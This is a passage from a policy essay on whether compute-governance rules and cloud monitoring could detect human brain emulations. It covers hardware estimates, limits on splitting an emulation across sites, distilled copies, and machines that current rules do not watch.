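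A brain simulation can get around the memory limit by regenerating its wiring instead of storing it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) mentions an early simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights and so regenerated the anatomy at every time step. CerebroSim also regenerates wiring, but neither method would work for a particular person's wiring.

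A slower emulation could use cheaper memory. At one hundredth of real time, it would read about 110 terabytes of synapse data a second instead of 11 petabytes. About 750 ordinary servers with 6 terabytes of main memory each could hold the whole brain, and each server would have to read 150 gigabytes and do 4 trillion operations a second. That is probably near the limit for a current server working with scattered data, and nobody has tried it. The smallest machine for a slow emulation might therefore be several hundred servers with no AI chips, drawing roughly a megawatt.

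Rules written for AI chips would not cover an emulation running on ordinary servers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that every cluster threshold so far is based only on processing speed, and proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An emulation held in GPU memory would need 3,500 times that much, whatever speed it ran at. But the proposal would not apply to ordinary servers, because it covers only memory attached to AI chips.

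At one hundredth of human speed, an emulated person would experience less than four days in a calendar year. A captor who wanted company or labour would get very little of either, but one who wanted a single secret might find that speed sufficient, since an hour of questioning would take about four days.

### How far apart the pieces could be

The parts of an emulation have to keep exchanging spikes. As Schöfmann and colleagues explain, each node of a simulator can advance on its own only for as long as the shortest synaptic delay, the time a spike takes to reach its target. If it went further, a spike could arrive after the moment when it should have taken effect. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so the greatest distance between two sites is:

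distance = 200,000 km/s × shortest delay × slowdown

With a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation running in real time has a one-way distance limit of 20 kilometres. At one hundredth of that speed, the delay lasts 10 milliseconds of clock time, and the limit rises to 2,000 kilometres.

| Shortest delay between sites | Real time | One tenth of real time | One hundredth of real time |
|---|---|---|---|
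| 0.1 milliseconds | 20 km | 200 km | 2,000 km |
| 1 millisecond | 200 km | 2,000 km | Anywhere on Earth |
| 10 milliseconds | 2,000 km | Anywhere on Earth | Anywhere on Earth |

All these distances are upper limits. They leave no time for calculation or for network switches, and cables rarely run straight.

Only connections that cross between sites limit how far apart the sites can be. Spikes between neighbouring neurons can arrive within a millisecond, while those between distant regions often take several milliseconds or more. An operator who kept each region in one building could therefore place the buildings much further apart than 20 kilometres. But the shortest delay between sites sets the limit, so a few fast fibres between regions would require the sites to be closer together. The operator could lengthen those delays in the program, although this would make the emulation less faithful.

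An emulation split between two sites, one for each half of the brain, need not send much data between them. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves. If each carried one spike a second and each spike took four bytes, the link between the sites would carry 6.4 gigabits a second, which many companies' leased lines could handle. At one hundredth of real time, it would carry 64 megabits a second, about as much as a few households streaming video.

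Cutting the brain in two would not hide it, however, because each half would still need about 28,000 H100s. To keep every site below the 16-H100 threshold, an operator would need about 3,500 sites, each with some 25 million neurons. Many short-delay connections between neighbouring patches of cortex would then cross between sites, so the sites would have to be within a few tens of kilometres of each other, or the emulation would have to run far below human speed.

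AI training is much easier to spread across sites than a brain emulation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that developers could carry out very large training runs on many small sites, at a higher cost, and that network delay has almost no effect. Each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Part of an emulated brain cannot run independently in this way, because what its neurons do next depends on spikes from the rest of the brain.

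This dependence would also help inspectors, because if they shut down one site of an emulation, the rest would have to stop or continue with part of the brain missing. Some recent training methods, by contrast, carry on when a site drops out, so the paper advises inspecting the suspected sites together.

### Would cloud companies notice a split emulation?

An operator might split an emulation across several cloud companies so that none of them saw the whole workload. Policy researchers call this compute structuring when it is done for AI training, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators could usually detect it. They reason from scenarios and have not tested detection on real workloads.

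They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, that these providers know their customers, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Their method marks a job as potential training if its total computation, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a set level. For each customer, it then adds up the marked jobs that ran either one after another or at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the sum is large enough, someone inspects the jobs.

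Disguising a job does not help much against this method, because a customer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation the job needs. Splitting it across sites does not help much either. Low-communication training methods have cut traffic between sites about 500-fold, but Seferis and Fist expect even a thousandfold cut to leave noticeable traffic at frontier scale, sent at regular intervals. They identify one case where the method would fail, in which the parts of a model could train with almost no exchange of data and be combined at the end.

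That failure case hardly applies to an emulation, since its parts have to exchange spikes throughout the run. The method might even flag a real-time emulation without linking the pieces. If ten providers each hosted a tenth of a 20,000-H100 emulation, each piece could do about 2 × 10^18 operations a second at peak. That is roughly twice the limit Seferis and Fist would set, which is about the speed needed to reach 10^26 operations in three years. They count theoretical capacity, so it would not matter that the emulation left most of it idle.

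Their argument applies less well to slow runs. Seferis and Fist treat a training run as harmless if the rules stretch it to three years or more, because better models will have overtaken it by then. An emulated person does not go out of date in this way, and one held captive is still captive when run slowly. The limit on data exchange would also need to change, because they derive it from the size of a frontier model and the number of updates in training, neither of which describes the flow of spikes between two halves of a brain.

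Even for AI, the method depends on providers sharing information. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that detection will be difficult without this, and that customers could probably mask their traffic. Seferis and Fist say the sharing is only partly in place and see the main obstacle as political, since several governments would have to coordinate. No provider has a tool that can recognise emulations, and Rahman and Tajdari note that the argument fails if a provider cannot recognise the workloads on its own machines.

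### A compressed copy of a person

An operator might get rid of the simulated neurons altogether through distillation, a common AI technique in which a small neural network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger model. A network trained to imitate a full emulation could be thousands of times smaller. It would keep a GPU's matrix circuits busy and answer requests as they came in, just as a chatbot does, so no classifier could distinguish it from ordinary AI inference by its power draw.

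A network trained only on what a person says and does would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, not an emulation, and it is doubtful that it would still be the same person. In an intermediate case, an engineer could replace one brain region at a time with a small network trained on the spikes entering and leaving that region. This would keep the brain's larger structure but discard the detail within each region.

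Imitating a person's next few sentences is also much easier than imitating how they would change over ten years. A distilled copy might sound right but form different memories, or none. Checking this would require running the full emulation for years as a comparison.

Legislators would have to decide what to forbid. A ban defined by internal steps would not cover the distilled copy, and one defined by behaviour might cover a chatbot trained on someone's letters. If the purpose were to prevent suffering, whether to ban the distilled copy would depend on whether it could feel anything. If the purpose were to protect people from being copied without consent, the distillation might make no difference.

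Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible for matching the brain's performance on tasks, with a best guess of 10^15. One H100 can reach about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers with its matrix circuits, which a distilled network could use. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, a distilled copy of a person might run on a single GPU.

Carlsmith warns against drawing that conclusion about any real computer, because his figures assume plentiful memory. An H100's 80 gigabytes hold 640 billion bits, so storing even one bit for each synapse in a human brain would fill 266 H100s. A copy of a person could therefore fit on one GPU only if nearly all the detail in their wiring is redundant, shared with other people or unimportant to who they are, and nobody knows how much of it is.

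Making the copy would be harder to hide than running it. The operator would first have to run the full emulation, perhaps for a long time, to produce examples, and then train the smaller network on them. Both steps would need a large machine, and training is the kind of work that existing monitors recognise best. The finished copy could run on hardware that millions of people and businesses own, and compute thresholds would not help find it.

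### When a data centre's worth of hardware fits in one room

Even a full emulation will need less space as hardware improves. The central estimate for an emulation without its weakest synapses is 20,000 H100s, which have 1.6 petabytes of memory in total. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists the memory and speed of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked chips that became common in 2025. Matching the 20,000 H100s would take about 116 of these cabinets for memory and about 122 for peak arithmetic, enough to fill a hall.

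If "one room" means ten cabinets, the memory in each cabinet has to grow almost twelvefold, and when that happens depends on the assumed growth rate. The largest memory on a leading Nvidia data-centre chip grew from 80 gigabytes in 2020 to 288 in 2025, a factor of 1.29 a year. Counting from the H100 of 2022, which also had 80 gigabytes, it grew by a factor of 1.53 a year. The estimates below assume that one of these rates continues from 2025 and that each cabinet still holds 72 chips.

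| Size of machine | Memory grows 1.53 times a year | Memory grows 1.29 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cabinets | 2031 | 2035 |
| One cabinet | 2036 | 2044 |

Enough processing power would fit earlier than enough memory, because processing speed has grown faster than memory. Keeping every synapse would take 2.8 times the memory and delay these dates by two to four years. At today's power per cabinet, ten cabinets would draw about a megawatt, as much as a thousand American homes, so the room would need an industrial electricity supply.

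Estimates based on cost give similar dates. At the paper's 2026 prices, 20,000 H100s with their servers and networking cost about $1 billion. The paper uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the arithmetic a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.37 a year. At that rate, equivalent hardware would cost $10 million in about 2041 and $2.5 million in 2045. If memory per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the price would not fall to $10 million until 2051.

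Experts expect a human brain emulation no earlier than the mid-2040s if nobody builds artificial general intelligence first. If hardware trends continue, the first one might need a cabinet or two instead of a data centre, and a capacity threshold designed for today's hardware would then be of little use. But the trends may slow down, and emulating a brain may require far more detail. At 10,000 compartments per neuron, $1 billion would not buy enough arithmetic capacity until about 2054.

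*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) found that hardware was the most likely cause of delay. It generated 100,000 scenarios with random assumptions about the emulation's level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and the progress of scanning and neuroscience. An emulation arrived once computing power, scanning and neuroscience were all sufficient. Among the scenarios that produced one, the median date was 2064. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

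Sandberg acknowledged that these shares were fragile. With a different set of historical computing data, neuroscience arrived last in 51% of cases. He also left memory out of the model because he assumed that enough storage would exist many years before enough processing power. For an event-driven emulation, enough processing power comes before enough storage.

A $1 billion machine is at the top of Sandberg's budget range, so the hardware for emulation at the 2025 level of detail roughly exists, while scanning and neuroscience are far behind. This resembles his scenarios in which neuroscience comes last. Sandberg pointed out that breakthroughs in those cases could come suddenly, after years in which the public saw no progress, and that $1 million might then run many emulations at once, usually fewer than 1,000 but billions in some scenarios. In scenarios where computing power came last, there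 was plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would work first.

### Machines that nobody is asked to watch

Current monitoring proposals focus on rented AI chips in large data centres. For a privately owned machine, nearly all the evidence would come from its purchase, its electricity supply and the people who work on site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates chip registries and rewards for whistleblowers as highly effective against private operators, but whistleblowing as weak against states. It expects scattered operations to be especially exposed to whistleblowing because they need staff at every site. An emulation in a single room would need very few people, so a whistleblower would be less likely to reveal it.

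Most monitoring proposals also don't cover consumer graphics cards, as Rahman and Tajdari note. These cards can run small brain models well, but an unpruned emulation of a human brain would need about 140,000 cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. They would use as much electricity as a large data centre, so consumer hardware matters mainly for distilled copies.

Rules that count floating-point operations or H100-equivalents work poorly for neuromorphic computers, many of which do little conventional arithmetic. Current neuromorphic computers are too limited to emulate a human brain, however. Schöfmann and colleagues note that a BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, so the standard patch of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips. A human brain would need about 1.3 billion. SpiNNaker, another neuromorphic system, at first ran that patch 20 times slower than real time, and reached real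 time only after its developers reorganised the work around that model.

Reprogrammable chips called FPGAs have done better. A system of 35 FPGA boards, neuroAIx, ran the same patch 20 times faster than real time, close to the record, without any AI chips. Changing the neuron model or the network often means redesigning the circuit, but that would matter less to someone who wanted to run one finished brain for years.

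State supercomputers come closest to being able to hold a human emulation today, and the largest brain simulations have run on them. The machines are publicly known, and many of the projects that receive time at civilian centres are public too. But a government using its own machine would be both customer and provider, and no existing rule would require it to tell outsiders what was running.
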